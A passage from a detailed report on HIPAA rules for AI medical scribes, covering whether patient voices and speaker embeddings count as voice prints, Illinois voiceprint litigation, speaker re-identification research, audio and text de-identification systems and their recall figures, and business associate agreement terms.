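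The HIPAA rules use the term "voice print" but do not define it. In technical use, it usually means a stored pattern for recognizing a speaker, such as the one a bank keeps for customers who log in by telephone. In current software, this is often a speaker embedding linked to a name or account. The legal dispute is whether an embedding counts as a voice print before anyone uses it to recognize a person, and whether the original recording counts too.

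AI scribes often calculate voice embeddings without identifying anyone. To separate the speakers in a transcript, a step called diarization, a program commonly calculates an embedding for each short stretch of audio and groups stretches with similar embeddings. Other software can work out which speaker is the doctor from what each one says, without needing the patient's identity.

To recognize Ruth by name, the software would also need an embedding from an earlier recording of her, stored with her name. Both embeddings are the same kind of data, so if the vendor keeps those from the transcribed conversation, someone could compare them next year with one made from Ruth's voicemail greeting. Deleting them once the transcript is ready prevents this. A provider should therefore ask its vendor how long it keeps both embeddings and audio.

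Some AI scribes may store a profile of the doctor's voice to label speakers more accurately. Safe Harbor generally allows the doctor's voice, like the doctor's name, to remain in de-identified data.

### Three readings of item P

HHS does not appear to have settled whether a patient's voice is itself an identifier. Its de-identification guidance repeats the list of identifiers but does not define "voice print" or discuss recorded speech.

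On the broad reading, every recording of a patient's voice contains the identifier. The main argument is that anyone who has the recording can calculate a voice print from it with free software, so releasing the audio amounts to releasing the print. The word "including" also supports this reading, because it makes voice prints only one example of a biometric identifier. HHS has stated that Safe Harbor does not allow the release of "parts or derivatives" of a listed identifier. Supporters might cite this statement too, but it does not help them, because the listed identifier is the voice print, which derives from the recording.

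A stronger objection to the broad reading is that the next item on the list, item Q, covers full-face photographs, which are plain captures of a face, whereas item P refers to prints. If the department had wanted to cover plain voice recordings, it could have listed them in the same way. The broad reading would also keep any unaltered speech from passing Safe Harbor, even a few seconds of a patient saying "aaah".

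The template reading limits item P to patterns that someone made to recognize a speaker. This is close to the dictionary meaning of "voiceprint", and it explains why the list does not mention recordings. Its weakness is that it depends on why the pattern was made. A fingerprint on a glass is still a fingerprint even though nobody made it for recognition, and HIPAA's definition of identifiable information depends on whether someone could use the information to identify a person.

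A provider that relied on the template reading to release embeddings left over from diarization would also face a problem under item R, the catch-all. HHS treats some codes scrambled without a secret key as identifiers, because the recipient may be able to work out whom they belong to. A speaker embedding has a similar weakness, since a recipient with the same free software and a named recording of Ruth could calculate a second embedding and compare it with the released one.

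Under the case-by-case reading, a recording is not a voice print, but item R or the actual knowledge condition may still prevent its release. HHS describes an identifying characteristic as anything that "distinguishes an individual and allows for identification". Most patients' voices would not identify them to a stranger, but a well-known broadcaster's would. Two of the department's examples of actual knowledge also fit voices well. Speaker recognition software with a library of named voices would be an algorithm that can identify the patients, and a researcher with a relative in the data might recognize the relative's voice.

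This reading is hard to apply, because a hospital would have to assess thousands of voices individually. It may also produce nearly the same result as the broad reading, since almost every voice qualifies if "allows for identification" includes identification by software.

The readings lead to different results for three things that a provider might want to release after removing all the spoken identifiers:

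| Material | Broad reading | Template reading | Case-by-case reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered audio | Not allowed | Allowed | Depends on the voice and the recipient |
| Embeddings left over from diarization | Not allowed | Outside item P, but item R may cover them | Item R probably covers them |
| A stored profile for recognizing the patient | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

For plain recordings, the template reading fits the rule's text best, though a provider that relied on it would still have to check item R and its own actual knowledge. But OCR could adopt the broad reading, and a provider cannot recall audio it has already released. It is therefore safer to alter the voice first or to use Expert Determination, which Wiepert and colleagues suggest for unaltered speech. The expert assesses the risk of identification and does not need to decide what a voice print is.

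### "Voiceprint" in Illinois law

Courts have examined the word "voiceprint" more closely under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The law requires private companies to obtain informed consent before collecting biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, but it does not define "voiceprint" either. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's note, lists damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and these add up quickly in a class action.

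In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, a customer sued over an AI voice assistant that took drive-through orders. Judge Charles Norgle's January 2022 opinion quotes the Illinois attorney general's view that a voiceprint "is not the same as a simple recording of a voice". The judge also wrote that pitch, volume or accent alone is not a voiceprint, because none of them can uniquely identify a person. He still let the main claim proceed, because the assistant analyzed speech in a way that a recording device does not, and the customer alleged that McDonald's used it to recognize returning customers.

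In a footnote, the judge added that a company can break the law by collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used" to identify someone. The opinion therefore gives the template reading some support on plain recordings, but not for its claim that a template's purpose matters.

Judge Susan Illston took a similar view of capability in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a case about voice messages on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it held only recordings, had never used them to identify the plaintiff and had never asked her to enroll her voice. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the judge held that the law applies if Meta could identify her, even without enrollment. She declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she made the decision in May 2026 and unsealed it in June,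 and that Meta's capabilities remain a disputed question of fact.

A test of whether data can identify someone can also favor the company. An earlier order in the same case, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes an appeals court ruling on "face signatures", which Meta calculated from faces in photographs. The appeals court ruled that they were not biometric identifiers because the evidence showed they could not identify anyone. A vendor might similarly argue that voice embeddings are not voiceprints if it uses them to separate two voices and then deletes them. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor stored the embeddings with a patient's name.

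Two pending cases concern diarization. Katelin Cruz alleges in the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against the meeting assistant Fireflies that the software captured her voiceprint when it distinguished her from other speakers and attributed statements to her in a transcript. UC Today reports that five Illinois residents similarly allege that diarization in Microsoft Teams creates speaker profiles from pitch, tone and timbre. Microsoft asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that its "routine transcription functions" do not personally identify anyone, according to Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026). If the plaintiffs are right, almost any software that labels speakers by their voices creates voiceprints.

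*When a voice becomes data* (Yelovets) reports nine related suits that Illinois voice professionals filed in May 2026 over the use of public recordings to develop AI systems. The suits are under way, and the plaintiffs had not proved their allegations as of October. Consent can decide a case before a court reaches the definition, at least outside Illinois law. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a California claim in September because the plaintiff had authorized Meta's use of his voice data.

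Patients will seldom be able to use the Illinois law against a clinic's AI scribe, because the law's definition of biometric identifiers excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. The Illinois decisions do not bind OCR. They also address a somewhat different question, because the judges considered what the company holding the data could do with it, while a provider that de-identifies audio usually plans to give it to someone else.

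### How well software can match a voice to a name

Wiepert and colleagues carried out an early test of the risk that patients could be identified by voice from clinical recordings with no names or other details attached. They imagined an attacker who has a library of named voices from the internet and tries to match as many nameless recordings to it as possible. Their main experiments used interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities. The library held 1,000 to 7,205 people and the nameless set 150 to 1,000, with only five people in both. The team repeated each setup 50 times with different speakers.

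The software found about two of the five people on average, however large the sets were, but false matches increased with the number of comparisons. At 100,000 comparisons, there were 0.02 false matches for every true one. At 3 million, true and false matches were about equal. At 6 million, there were 1.41 false matches for every true one, so an attacker would have had roughly two correct names and three wrong ones, without knowing which were which.

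The low overlap explains much of this result. When the team also put every nameless speaker in the library, there were only 0.008 false matches per true match at 6 million comparisons. An outsider is unlikely to have named recordings of all of a hospital's patients, but a telephone company or the hospital's own call center might have recordings of many of them.

The team also used recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients, most of whom had speech disorders, performing set tasks such as repeating a sentence or holding a vowel. When the library contained sentences, unnamed recordings of sentences were the easiest to match, with 0.54 false matches per true one, while held vowels were almost impossible to match, with 98.5. But when both sets contained held vowels, the figure fell to 0.39. Connected speech was easier to match only when the recordings came from different tasks, which is the more realistic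 case because few people post recordings of themselves holding a vowel. A clinic visit consists mostly of connected speech, so it offers little of the protection that isolated sounds gave.

Small searches are more dangerous because they include fewer people who could be mistaken for the right one. In the celebrity experiments, the software produced about one false match for every 2.5 million comparisons. Someone checking 20 recordings from a small-town clinic against named voice messages from 50 residents would make only 1,000 comparisons. At the same error rate, a false match would turn up in about one of every 2,500 such searches, so nearly any match would be correct. Real clinic audio could be harder to match, though. The Mayo sentences produced about one false match for every two true ones in only 27,500 comparisons. That test used a more lenient threshold for a match, shorter recordings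 and patients who all repeated the same sentence.

Other information about a patient can narrow an attacker's search. If half the people in both sets are men, an attacker who compares only men with men reduces 6 million comparisons to 1.5 million. Even without the listed identifiers, the conversation in a clinic recording often reveals the patient's sex, approximate age and illness. If a patient mentions publicly that they took part in a study, an attacker can search for that one voice.

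Wiepert and colleagues concluded that the practical risk was low when the search was large enough. They thought they had probably overestimated the risk, because the developers of their software had already trained it on most of the celebrity recordings. But they did not test ordinary conversations between doctors and patients, and they warned that better speaker identification could increase the risk substantially. Their figures date from March 2024, so an expert assessing clinic audio in December 2026 should test current software on recordings like those from the clinic. HHS does not require an expiry date for such assessments, but notes that some experts set one because technology changes.

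Companies that work with voice data are less confident that it can be anonymized. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* (Yuhan, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from early 2025 with representatives of eleven companies (three in the United States) that look for signs of disease in speech. One representative called voice data personally identifiable "in and of itself". Another said that full anonymization might be impossible, so a hacked database of voices could be a serious incident. A third said that changing the voices would make the recordings useless for the company's work.

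The interviews record what these companies believe and don't measure how often someone could identify a speaker. The sample is small and probably favors companies that had already thought about privacy, because the researchers recruited it through a network that promotes data standards. Even so, one company said it gives anonymized data to research organizations free of charge. Yuhan and colleagues want regulators to reassess how HIPAA classifies voice.

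The problem the third representative described may soon also affect AI scribes. According to Yuhan and colleagues, Canary Speech is working with Microsoft to add voice analysis to the scribe Dragon Copilot to help detect mental health and cognitive conditions. Developers of such features need recordings that preserve the small irregularities in a patient's speech, but altering the voice to hide the patient's identity could remove those irregularities.

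## How identifiers are removed from recordings and notes, and how well it works

HIPAA's two de-identification methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, both leave a risk that someone will identify a patient, even when a provider applies them properly. HHS describes that risk as very small but not zero.

Safe Harbor makes no allowance for an error rate, so a transcript with one recognizable surname left in it does not meet the standard. Names are harder to remove from a conversation than from a billing table, where someone can delete the column of names, because they can turn up in any sentence. Someone has to read the whole transcript or rely on software that will miss a few. Expert Determination can accommodate a known rate of misses because the expert judges the remaining risk.

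A patient's voice may itself count as an identifier, so a provider that wants to share recordings usually needs to alter the voice, have an expert assess the recordings, or do both. Altering the voice is not enough if software can still link the altered voice to the original, and an expert can test for this.

### What an expert assesses and documents

The expert does not need a particular degree or certificate. If OCR reviews a determination, it looks at the expert's training and experience de-identifying health information. HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk. The expert defines it based on the anticipated recipient's ability to identify people, so the same recordings might meet the standard for release to a university team under contract but not for publication on the web.

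HHS describes a process in which the expert estimates how easily the recipient could identify patients, recommends changes, applies the ones the provider accepts and then measures the risk again. This can take several rounds. The expert must document the methods and results, and OCR can ask to see the documentation. A determination can cover a method of producing data as well as a single data set, which suits a clinic that creates new transcripts every day.

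Experts rate the risk that a detail will identify someone by considering whether it stays the same over time, whether it also appears in a source that includes names, and how well it distinguishes one person from another. A blood glucose reading is low risk because it changes and rarely appears outside medical records. A date of birth is high risk. The guidance does not include a rating for voices, but a voice would be high risk by all three criteria. Ruth, the patient in the worked exchange, will sound much the same next year, her voicemail greeting may include her name, and software can distinguish her voice from most other people's.

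If the risk of identification is too high, the expert can remove details, make them less precise or alter them slightly. For tables, a common method called k-anonymity changes the data until every record matches at least *k* people on the details a recipient could look up. OCR does not prescribe a value for *k*. The method is hard to apply to conversation because almost every transcript is unique, and making two match would destroy most of their content. An expert assessing transcripts therefore has to focus on details that also appear in named sources and on who will receive the data. The expert may require the recipient to agree not to identify anyone, although the rule does not require such an agreement.

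### How software edits a recording

Most systems for removing spoken identifiers follow a similar sequence:

1. Speech recognition produces a transcript and notes when each word or turn begins and ends.
2. Other software searches the transcript for identifiers and may choose a substitute for each.
3. The system uses the times to find the matching stretch of sound.
4. It mutes that stretch, covers it with a tone or generates new speech that contains the substitute.
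5. A voice converter changes how each speaker sounds throughout the recording. Some systems do this before step 4.

Roller and colleagues also describe a simpler option, in which a text-to-speech program reads the cleaned transcript aloud. This removes the patient's voice entirely, along with the hesitation, breathlessness and tone that may be the reason a researcher wanted audio.

Two lines from Ruth's visit show the difference between muting and replacing:

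| Original | Muted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "Call me Ruth. I turned ninety-one on Sunday." | "Call me [tone]. I turned [tone] on [tone]." | "Call me Joan. I'm over ninety." |
| "I'm her daughter, Karen. She lives with me in Tarn Hollow." | "I'm her daughter, [tone]. She lives with me in [tone]." | "I'm her daughter, Alice. She lives with me in Millbrook." |

Muting is easier to check, but it removes Ruth's age group, which Safe Harbor allows the clinic to keep. Replacement keeps the conversation easy to follow and can also conceal names the software misses, an effect researchers call hiding in plain sight. A listener may not be able to tell a missed name from the invented ones around it, whereas a missed name stands out among tones. This protection requires the software to replace each name consistently. If Ruth becomes Joan in one sentence and stays Ruth in the next, the listener learns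 that the software changed a name and which name is real.

Dates are harder to replace because doctors need the intervals between them. *SHIELD* shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so that a follow-up two weeks after surgery stayed two weeks after surgery. Safe Harbor probably does not allow this, because a shifted date still derives from the real one and HHS does not allow derivatives of listed identifiers. An expert could approve it.

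Step 3 can fail even when the transcript is good. Singh and colleagues tried Canary, a speech recognition program that transcribed about as accurately as its competitors but did not supply the turn and timing links their system needed. The system made 2 of 481 planned replacements with one speaker-separation program and 3 of 596 with another.

### AegisVox

AegisVox, which Singh and colleagues at Oracle Health AI described in October 2026, carries out the whole sequence. Its 390 simulated or non-patient recordings total 63.6 hours and consist of 272 interviews about respiratory illness, 57 mock consultations and 61 emergency calls in French.

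A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the full transcript, lists the identifiers and chooses one substitute for each to use throughout the conversation. It is instructed not to change symptoms, drugs, doses or other clinical facts. Each speaker is assigned one of 4,062 recorded voices, and a converter applies it to everything that person says. If a turn contains an identifier, a second program then regenerates the whole turn with the substitute.

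The team compared two programs for that last step on the same 601 planned replacements. They used GPT-5.4 to judge the results from transcripts that two speech recognition programs made of the new audio.

| Result | F5-TTS | VoiceCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute present | 535 (89%) | 453 (75%) |
| Original identifier still present | 28 | 21 |
| Unclear whether the original remained | 40 | 92 |
| Original confirmed absent | 533 | 487 |

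VoiceCraft also failed to generate one turn. In the best result, therefore, 68 of 601 identifiers survived or may have survived. Some of the failures came from planning. In 12 of the 28 F5-TTS cases and 12 of the 21 VoiceCraft cases, the text that the system intended to speak still contained the original identifier.

Nobody had marked every identifier in the recordings by hand, so the test could not measure how many the detector missed. On a separate set of invented queries, the detector found 95.2 per cent of identifiers when the match had to be exact and 98.9 per cent when the boundaries could be slightly off. But those queries are short and typed, and the team warns against combining the two sets of figures into an overall privacy rate.

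GPT-5.4 measured the damage to the medical content by extracting 25,778 clinical facts, such as a patient's denial of a penicillin allergy, from transcripts of the original audio and looking for them in new transcripts. New transcripts of the unaltered audio preserved 97.0 per cent of the facts. Transcripts made after voice conversion alone preserved 77.9 per cent, and those made after identifiers were also replaced preserved about 77 per cent with either program.

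A doctor listening to the converted audio might lose less than a fifth of the facts, because the new voices may confuse speech recognition more than they confuse people. The estimate also depends on which language model judges the facts. On a sample of 600 facts from the converted audio, a second model judged 91 per cent preserved, compared with GPT-5.4's 76 per cent. But the drop would affect anyone who planned to transcribe the altered recordings, as most researchers would. Some facts also came out wrong, which can be worse than losing them. GPT-5.4 found that new transcripts of the original audio contradicted 95 facts, compared with 391 for audio converted with VoiceCraft and 479 for F5-TTS.

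When the team added room noise before processing, the share of conversations that kept events in the right order fell by 12.1 percentage points.

The team also tested whether software could link a converted voice to the original speaker. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set to make false matches and miss true ones at the same rate. Zero means perfect linking and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Across whole conversations, the rate was about 37 per cent for voice conversion alone and for both full versions. The software did better than chance, but the converted voices were much harder to link than ordinary speech usually is.

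The team could match converted voices to their original speakers only by treating lower similarity scores as evidence of a match, because a converted voice tended to resemble its source less than it resembled the other people in the conversation. A likely reason is that AegisVox deliberately picks a new voice unlike the original, which gives a clue to an attacker who knows the method.

The average also hid a weakness in the edited passages. F5-TTS replaced more names than VoiceCraft, but its equal error rate in those passages was 11.3 points lower, which means its speakers were easier to link. In an earlier test of the conversion step against a much larger set of other speakers, two recognition programs had equal error rates of 30 and 35 per cent. An attacker who had trained software on converted speech would probably do better, but none of these tests included one.

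Singh and colleagues state that none of their rates establishes HIPAA compliance. Under Safe Harbor, any recording that contains one of the 28 or 21 surviving identifiers would fail. Under Expert Determination, an expert could use the figures to support an assessment but would still have to test real visits from the clinic and consider the particular recipient. The team suggests that people inspect uncertain edits before release and that providers restrict access to the altered audio.

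### Voice changes that remove signs of illness

The best way to disguise a voice depends on what the recipient wants to study. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of changing a voice on 14 tasks in which software looks for signs of illness in speech, including depression, Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and voice disorders. A method passed if the equal error rate was at least 20 per cent and the software's accuracy at detecting illness fell by less than three percentage points. If recordings contained sensitive words, the system also had to locate them well enough.

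The best single method passed 8 of the 14 tasks. The software's accuracy fell most for voice disorders. Transcribing the speech and generating it again reduced accuracy almost to chance, presumably because the new voice was healthy. Methods that shift the resonances of the voice kept more of the clinical signs, but the one that preserved speech best was also the least effective at hiding the speaker's identity.

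Cui and colleagues then built CASA, a system that tries different methods and settings for each task and adjusts them until the result passes. It passed on all 14 tasks. When an attacker trained on the altered speech, the average equal error rate was 34 per cent, close to the AegisVox figure.

Passing this test is much easier than meeting the Safe Harbor standard for de-identification. The test required a score of 0.75 out of 1 for locating sensitive words, which a system could reach while missing a quarter of them. CASA scored 0.86 on calls to a psychological crisis line, where people mentioned names, home locations and telephone numbers. A clinic would need a better detector, or a person checking the output, before it relied on such a system to remove identifiers from what patients say.

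### Results on written notes

Researchers have tested identifier removal far more on text than on audio. Their main measure is recall, the share of identifiers that the software finds. Precision is the share of removed items that were actually identifiers. The results below come from written notes, and transcripts are probably harder to de-identify. Roller and colleagues point to broken sentences, interruptions and references that only the people in the room understand.

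Recent systems do well on familiar material. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model, and ran them all on one workstation so that no text left the site. On intensive care nursing notes, the version designed to catch the most identifiers found 98.9 per cent of them, missing 10 of 889, but nearly half of the passages it removed were not identifiers.

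On hospital discharge summaries, the same version found 95.3 per cent of identifiers. The originals were already gone, so Burkin had filled the blanks with invented ones. Nearly all the misses were names in blanks where the surrounding words didn't show what had been there.

Recall is measured against human annotations, which can be incomplete. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on the cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, with 96.0 per cent recall, compared with 75.9 per cent for TiDE, a system from Stanford. TiDE normally also receives a list of each patient's known details, but it did not have one in this test.

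The models had also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged them all to be identifiers, mostly local shorthand and building names. The team then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreement. With a standard prompt, Sonnet's recall on those notes fell from 97.2 to 84.7 per cent, although its output was no worse. When the prompt named the local categories, recall against the corrected key rose to 98.0 per cent.

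The legal problem is smaller than that drop suggests, because the team chose the worst ten notes and Safe Harbor may not require removing everything they added. But a clinic buying software based on a published recall figure should ask who marked the identifiers and whether they knew the hospital. It should also give the software a list of its own building names, abbreviations and codes.

Asking a model to check its own work is a less reliable remedy. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 setups that used several passes or several models, and none improved the overall balance of recall and precision. When Burkin had a language model review its own findings, the model discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

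Software that works at one hospital may fail at another. In *SHIELD*, the best small model trained on Stanford notes found 79 per cent of hospital names in other Stanford notes, but 39 per cent in an older collection from elsewhere. Safe Harbor often allows the treating hospital's name to stay, so missing the names of other places is more worrying. None of the four large language models in that test found more than 66 per cent of locations, a category that includes towns and addresses.

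A model trained on one kind of clinical note can still find most identifiers in another. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on Canadian referral letters and tested them on American discharge summaries. BERT, a small and fairly old type of language model, found 98 per cent of identifying words in the summaries. Qwen-7B, a larger model, found 90 per cent in the letters but 64 per cent in the summaries.

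The same study found that some patients were less well protected than others. BERT was trained on notes with typical US names and addresses, and its recall on such notes was 99 per cent. When the team inserted identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, recall fell to between 75 and 83 per cent. Training on a wider mix of identifiers raised it above 99 per cent in every case. A clinic with many immigrant patients should therefore test software on names like theirs, because an average across all patients could hide the difference.

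Removing too much also causes harm, because it can change clinical information. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 items that Llama-3.3, a large language model, had wrongly removed from referral letters, and another 500 from discharge summaries. A computer scientist and a physician judged that 18 per cent of the removals from the letters and 50 per cent of those from the summaries changed clinical information. Physicians rated most of these changes as high-impact. When an older program, Deidentify, was used on the summaries, 89 per cent of its wrongful removals changed clinical information.

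Aghakasiri and colleagues also found that three kinds of system became less accurate as documents got longer, with scores combining recall and precision falling by 5 to 25 per cent. A transcript is usually longer than the note made from it, so a vendor's figures for notes may overstate how well its system works on transcripts.

### Why 99 per cent recall can leave many visits exposed

Recall is the share of all identifiers that the software finds, but a patient's privacy depends on whether it missed any in their own record. If the software finds each identifier independently with probability *r*, the chance that it misses at least one of the *n* identifiers in a visit is 1 − *r*ⁿ.

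The example exchange with Ruth has 12 marked details in ten lines. The 494 discharge summaries that Burkin used for the final results had 29,023 identifiers, or about 59 each. The table shows the share of visits with at least one missed identifier.

| Identifiers in the visit | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 11% | 1% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 6% |

At 99 per cent recall, a hospital that released 1,000 records with 59 identifiers each would expect about 450 records to still contain at least one identifier. To reduce that to 10 records, the software would need a recall of about 99.98 per cent, which is higher than any of the overall results above.

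The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. Software that fails to recognize an unusual surname may miss it every time, so misses would affect fewer records than calculated but reveal more in each. Not every miss leads to someone identifying the patient, and a surviving full name is far more likely to do so than the date of a blood test. Safe Harbor requires the removal of both, whereas an expert can take the difference in risk into account. A hospital that relies on automatic software for thousands of visits will therefore find it easier to justify releasing the records under Expert Determination, with people checking a sample to estimate what the software missed.

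### Whether Safe Harbor still protects patients

The calculation concerns identifiers that software fails to remove. A separate dispute is whether patients are safe even when nothing on the list remains.

One argument that the standard is outdated is that it now has to cover conversations in which patients mention jobs, accidents, relatives and local events, most of which are not on the list. HHS notes that a narrative about a patient's history or lifestyle may readily allow identification. Its guidance dates from 2012, when connecting such details to a name took a skilled researcher a lot of time. A language model can now read thousands of transcripts, pick out the unusual facts and search the web for them. Yet under the guidance, HHS does not expect a provider to assume that every recipient can do this.

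Direct evidence from language models is limited. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Morris and colleagues, called DIRI, that used a language model to re-identify patients in order to test de-identification, and they conclude that even strong systems leave notes vulnerable. Such a test does not by itself show that the legal standard is inadequate, because if the model identifies a patient from a name or date the software left in the note, the note never met Safe Harbor.

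The Washington State research, which used news reports to match patients to their records, has a similar limitation. Palacios and colleagues do not say whether those discharge records met Safe Harbor, and the patients had already appeared in the news. The research does show that an attacker can use a newspaper to put names to records, as someone could use the story about the oldest bookkeeper in Oregon to identify Ruth.

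Defenders of the standard can point to how much the Safe Harbor list removes. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. With only the year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code, which Safe Harbor generally allows, the figure is about 0.04 per cent, or one person in 2,500. To identify someone from a unique record, an attacker also needs a source with names and a way to connect it to the record. Such sources can be hard to get. When HHS wrote the guidance, North Carolina gave away its voter list, but Wisconsin charged more than $15,000. For voices, Wiepert and colleagues judged the practical risk low when the search was large.

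These figures apply better to tables of data than to transcripts. The 0.04 per cent estimate comes from testimony in 2007 and covers three facts about a person, while a conversation may contain dozens, some of which may also appear in news stories or on social media. Neither side's evidence measures how often a current language model with web access could identify patients from transcripts that fully met Safe Harbor. A hospital could test this on its own transcripts before releasing them, using staff who already have permission to see the records. If the model identified patients, the hospital would have actual knowledge that those transcripts could identify them, and could no longer rely on Safe Harbor unless it removed more information.

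## What the vendor must agree to as a business associate

Removing identifiers helps a provider share recordings with outsiders, but in everyday use, an AI scribe's vendor receives the audio with every name, date and voice still in it. HIPAA allows the provider to send that audio only under a business associate agreement, in which the vendor promises in writing to protect it.

### Which vendors are business associates

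An AI scribe vendor generally meets the definition of a business associate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2020), a vendor qualifies if it does any one of creating, receiving, maintaining or transmitting PHI for the provider.

In 2003, before software did the job, HHS guidance gave an independent medical transcriptionist who works for a physician as an example of a business associate. OCR's June 2022 guidance on telephone appointments covers technology closer to AI scribes. Under that guidance, a provider needs a business associate agreement with the developer of an app that stores recordings or transcripts in the developer's cloud, or one that translates what the patient and clinician say to each other.

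A vendor that deletes audio as soon as it has transcribed it is still a business associate. In the translation example, OCR required an agreement because the app creates and receives PHI, and OCR did not mention storage. A scribe vendor that deletes the audio within seconds has still received it and created a transcript from it. Quick deletion does reduce how much data could be stolen.

A vendor that turns speech into text cannot avoid a business associate agreement by calling itself a conduit, meaning a service that only carries PHI from one place to another, like the post office. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”*, an answer about cloud service providers (CSPs), limits this exception to companies that only transmit PHI, with at most temporary storage along the way. The mobile network that carries audio from Dr Osei's phone to the vendor is a conduit and needs no agreement.

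A cloud company that stores encrypted PHI without the key is still a business associate, according to HHS, because encryption does not stop malware from corrupting the data or keep the data available in an emergency. This affects the vendor's host more than the vendor, whose software normally has to decrypt the audio to transcribe it. HHS lets a host that cannot read the data divide security duties with its customer if they confirm the division in writing. For example, the customer can control who logs in while the host handles encryption and protects its own administrative tools.

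A vendor can successfully argue that it is not a business associate if its software runs entirely on the provider's own machines. HHS's *Is a software vendor a business associate of a covered entity?* explains that selling software does not make a company a business associate if it has no access to the customer's PHI, but a company that looks at patient information while fixing a fault is one. A clinic therefore needs an agreement before it emails a garbled draft to the vendor's help desk or uses software that automatically attaches part of the transcript to an error report. A clinic that buys this kind of scribe should check what its support arrangements send out, or sign an agreement anyway.

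HHS explains that any company meeting the definition of a business associate must follow the relevant HIPAA rules, whether or not it has signed an agreement. If the vendor refuses to sign one, a covered provider cannot lawfully use its product for patients' visits.

### The terms of the agreement

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures* (2014) sets out the required terms as HHS wrote them in January 2013. The provider and the vendor can put these terms in a separate document or in the main service contract.

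| Required term | What it means for audio, transcripts and drafts |
|---|---|
| Permitted and required uses | The agreement states what the vendor may do with the files, such as transcribing the audio and drafting the note |
| No other use or disclosure | The vendor may not play a patient's recording at a sales demonstration |
| Safeguards | The vendor protects temporary audio files and unsigned drafts as well as finished notes, and follows the Security Rule for all of them |
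| Reporting | The vendor tells the provider if an employee listens to a recording out of curiosity, or if a draft goes to the wrong clinic |
| Subcontractors | Any company that handles the files for the vendor accepts the same restrictions |
| Access | The vendor supplies a patient's files when the patient has a right to a copy |
| Amendment | The vendor adds corrections to the copies it holds |
| Accounting of disclosures | The vendor keeps track of certain disclosures, such as giving a recording to a court |
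| The provider's own duties | If the vendor answers patients' requests for the provider, it follows the Privacy Rule's terms for doing so |
| Records for HHS | HHS can examine the vendor's practices and records, such as its logs of who opened a transcript |
| Return or destruction | When the contract ends, the vendor returns or destroys every copy, if feasible |
| Termination | The provider may end the contract if the vendor violates a material term |

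The clause on permitted uses deserves the most attention. In general, it cannot allow the vendor to do anything the Privacy Rule would forbid the provider to do. As exceptions, the vendor may use PHI for its own "proper management and administration" and may combine data from several providers to analyze their operations, which the rule calls data aggregation. HHS's optional *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) offers either a list of permitted purposes or a reference to whatever the service contract requires. The second option is convenient but risky, because the contract may describe a service much broader than drafting notes.

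HHS also advises the parties to state whether the vendor may use PHI to produce de-identified data, how it will do so and how it may use the result. HIPAA does not limit the use of properly de-identified transcripts, so these terms partly determine whether a scribe vendor may train its models on patient data.

According to the Security Rule text that Bricker reproduces, the vendor must also report any security incident it becomes aware of. The sample provisions suggest that the parties may want to set a stricter reporting deadline than the law does and agree in advance on who will notify patients.

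Access and amendment are harder for a scribe than for a billing service. The agreement has to work whether or not patients have a right to the audio, so the vendor should be able to find all the files from any one patient's visits. The parties can choose whether the vendor gives copies to the provider or directly to the patient. For corrections, the sample clause lets the vendor make the change or "take other measures as necessary". The second option is useful for recordings. If Ruth misstates the year of her hip replacement and later has the note corrected, the vendor can't sensibly rewrite the audio but could attach the correction to the file.

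The term on records gives HHS, but not the provider, a right to examine the vendor's practices. A hospital that wants to inspect the vendor's deletion logs has to negotiate for that right, and Foley & Lardner recommend doing so.

When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy PHI "in any form", including old drafts in a web application, backup copies and logs that contain patients' names. If that isn't feasible for some files, perhaps because a backup mixes them with other clinics' files, the contract's protections continue for as long as the vendor holds them. The vendor may use those files only for the purposes that make returning or destroying them infeasible. HHS offers alternative wording for a vendor that needs to keep some PHI for its own administration or legal responsibilities. The agreement can also require the vendor to transfer the PHI to another business associate,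 which helps a clinic that is changing scribe vendors.

These required terms address deletion only at the end of the contract, so a vendor that serves a clinic for ten years could keep all ten years of audio without breaching them. A clinic that wants each recording deleted a week after the visit must write that into the agreement. Foley & Lardner add that the deletion schedule must allow for legal retention requirements and litigation holds, which are orders to preserve records that a lawsuit may need.

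The regulation allows a less demanding contract, called a data use agreement, when a provider gives a business associate only a limited data set for health care operations. This is little use for a scribe, because a limited data set must exclude names and the audio of a visit usually contains them.

### What the vendor owes by law

Until 2009, a vendor's duties came mainly from its contract. Congress then made business associates directly liable for some of the HIPAA requirements, and OCR set out the details in a 2013 rule. HHS lists ten failures for which OCR can take action against the vendor itself:

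1. withholding records from HHS or refusing to cooperate with an investigation
2. retaliating against someone for filing a HIPAA complaint or opposing a violation
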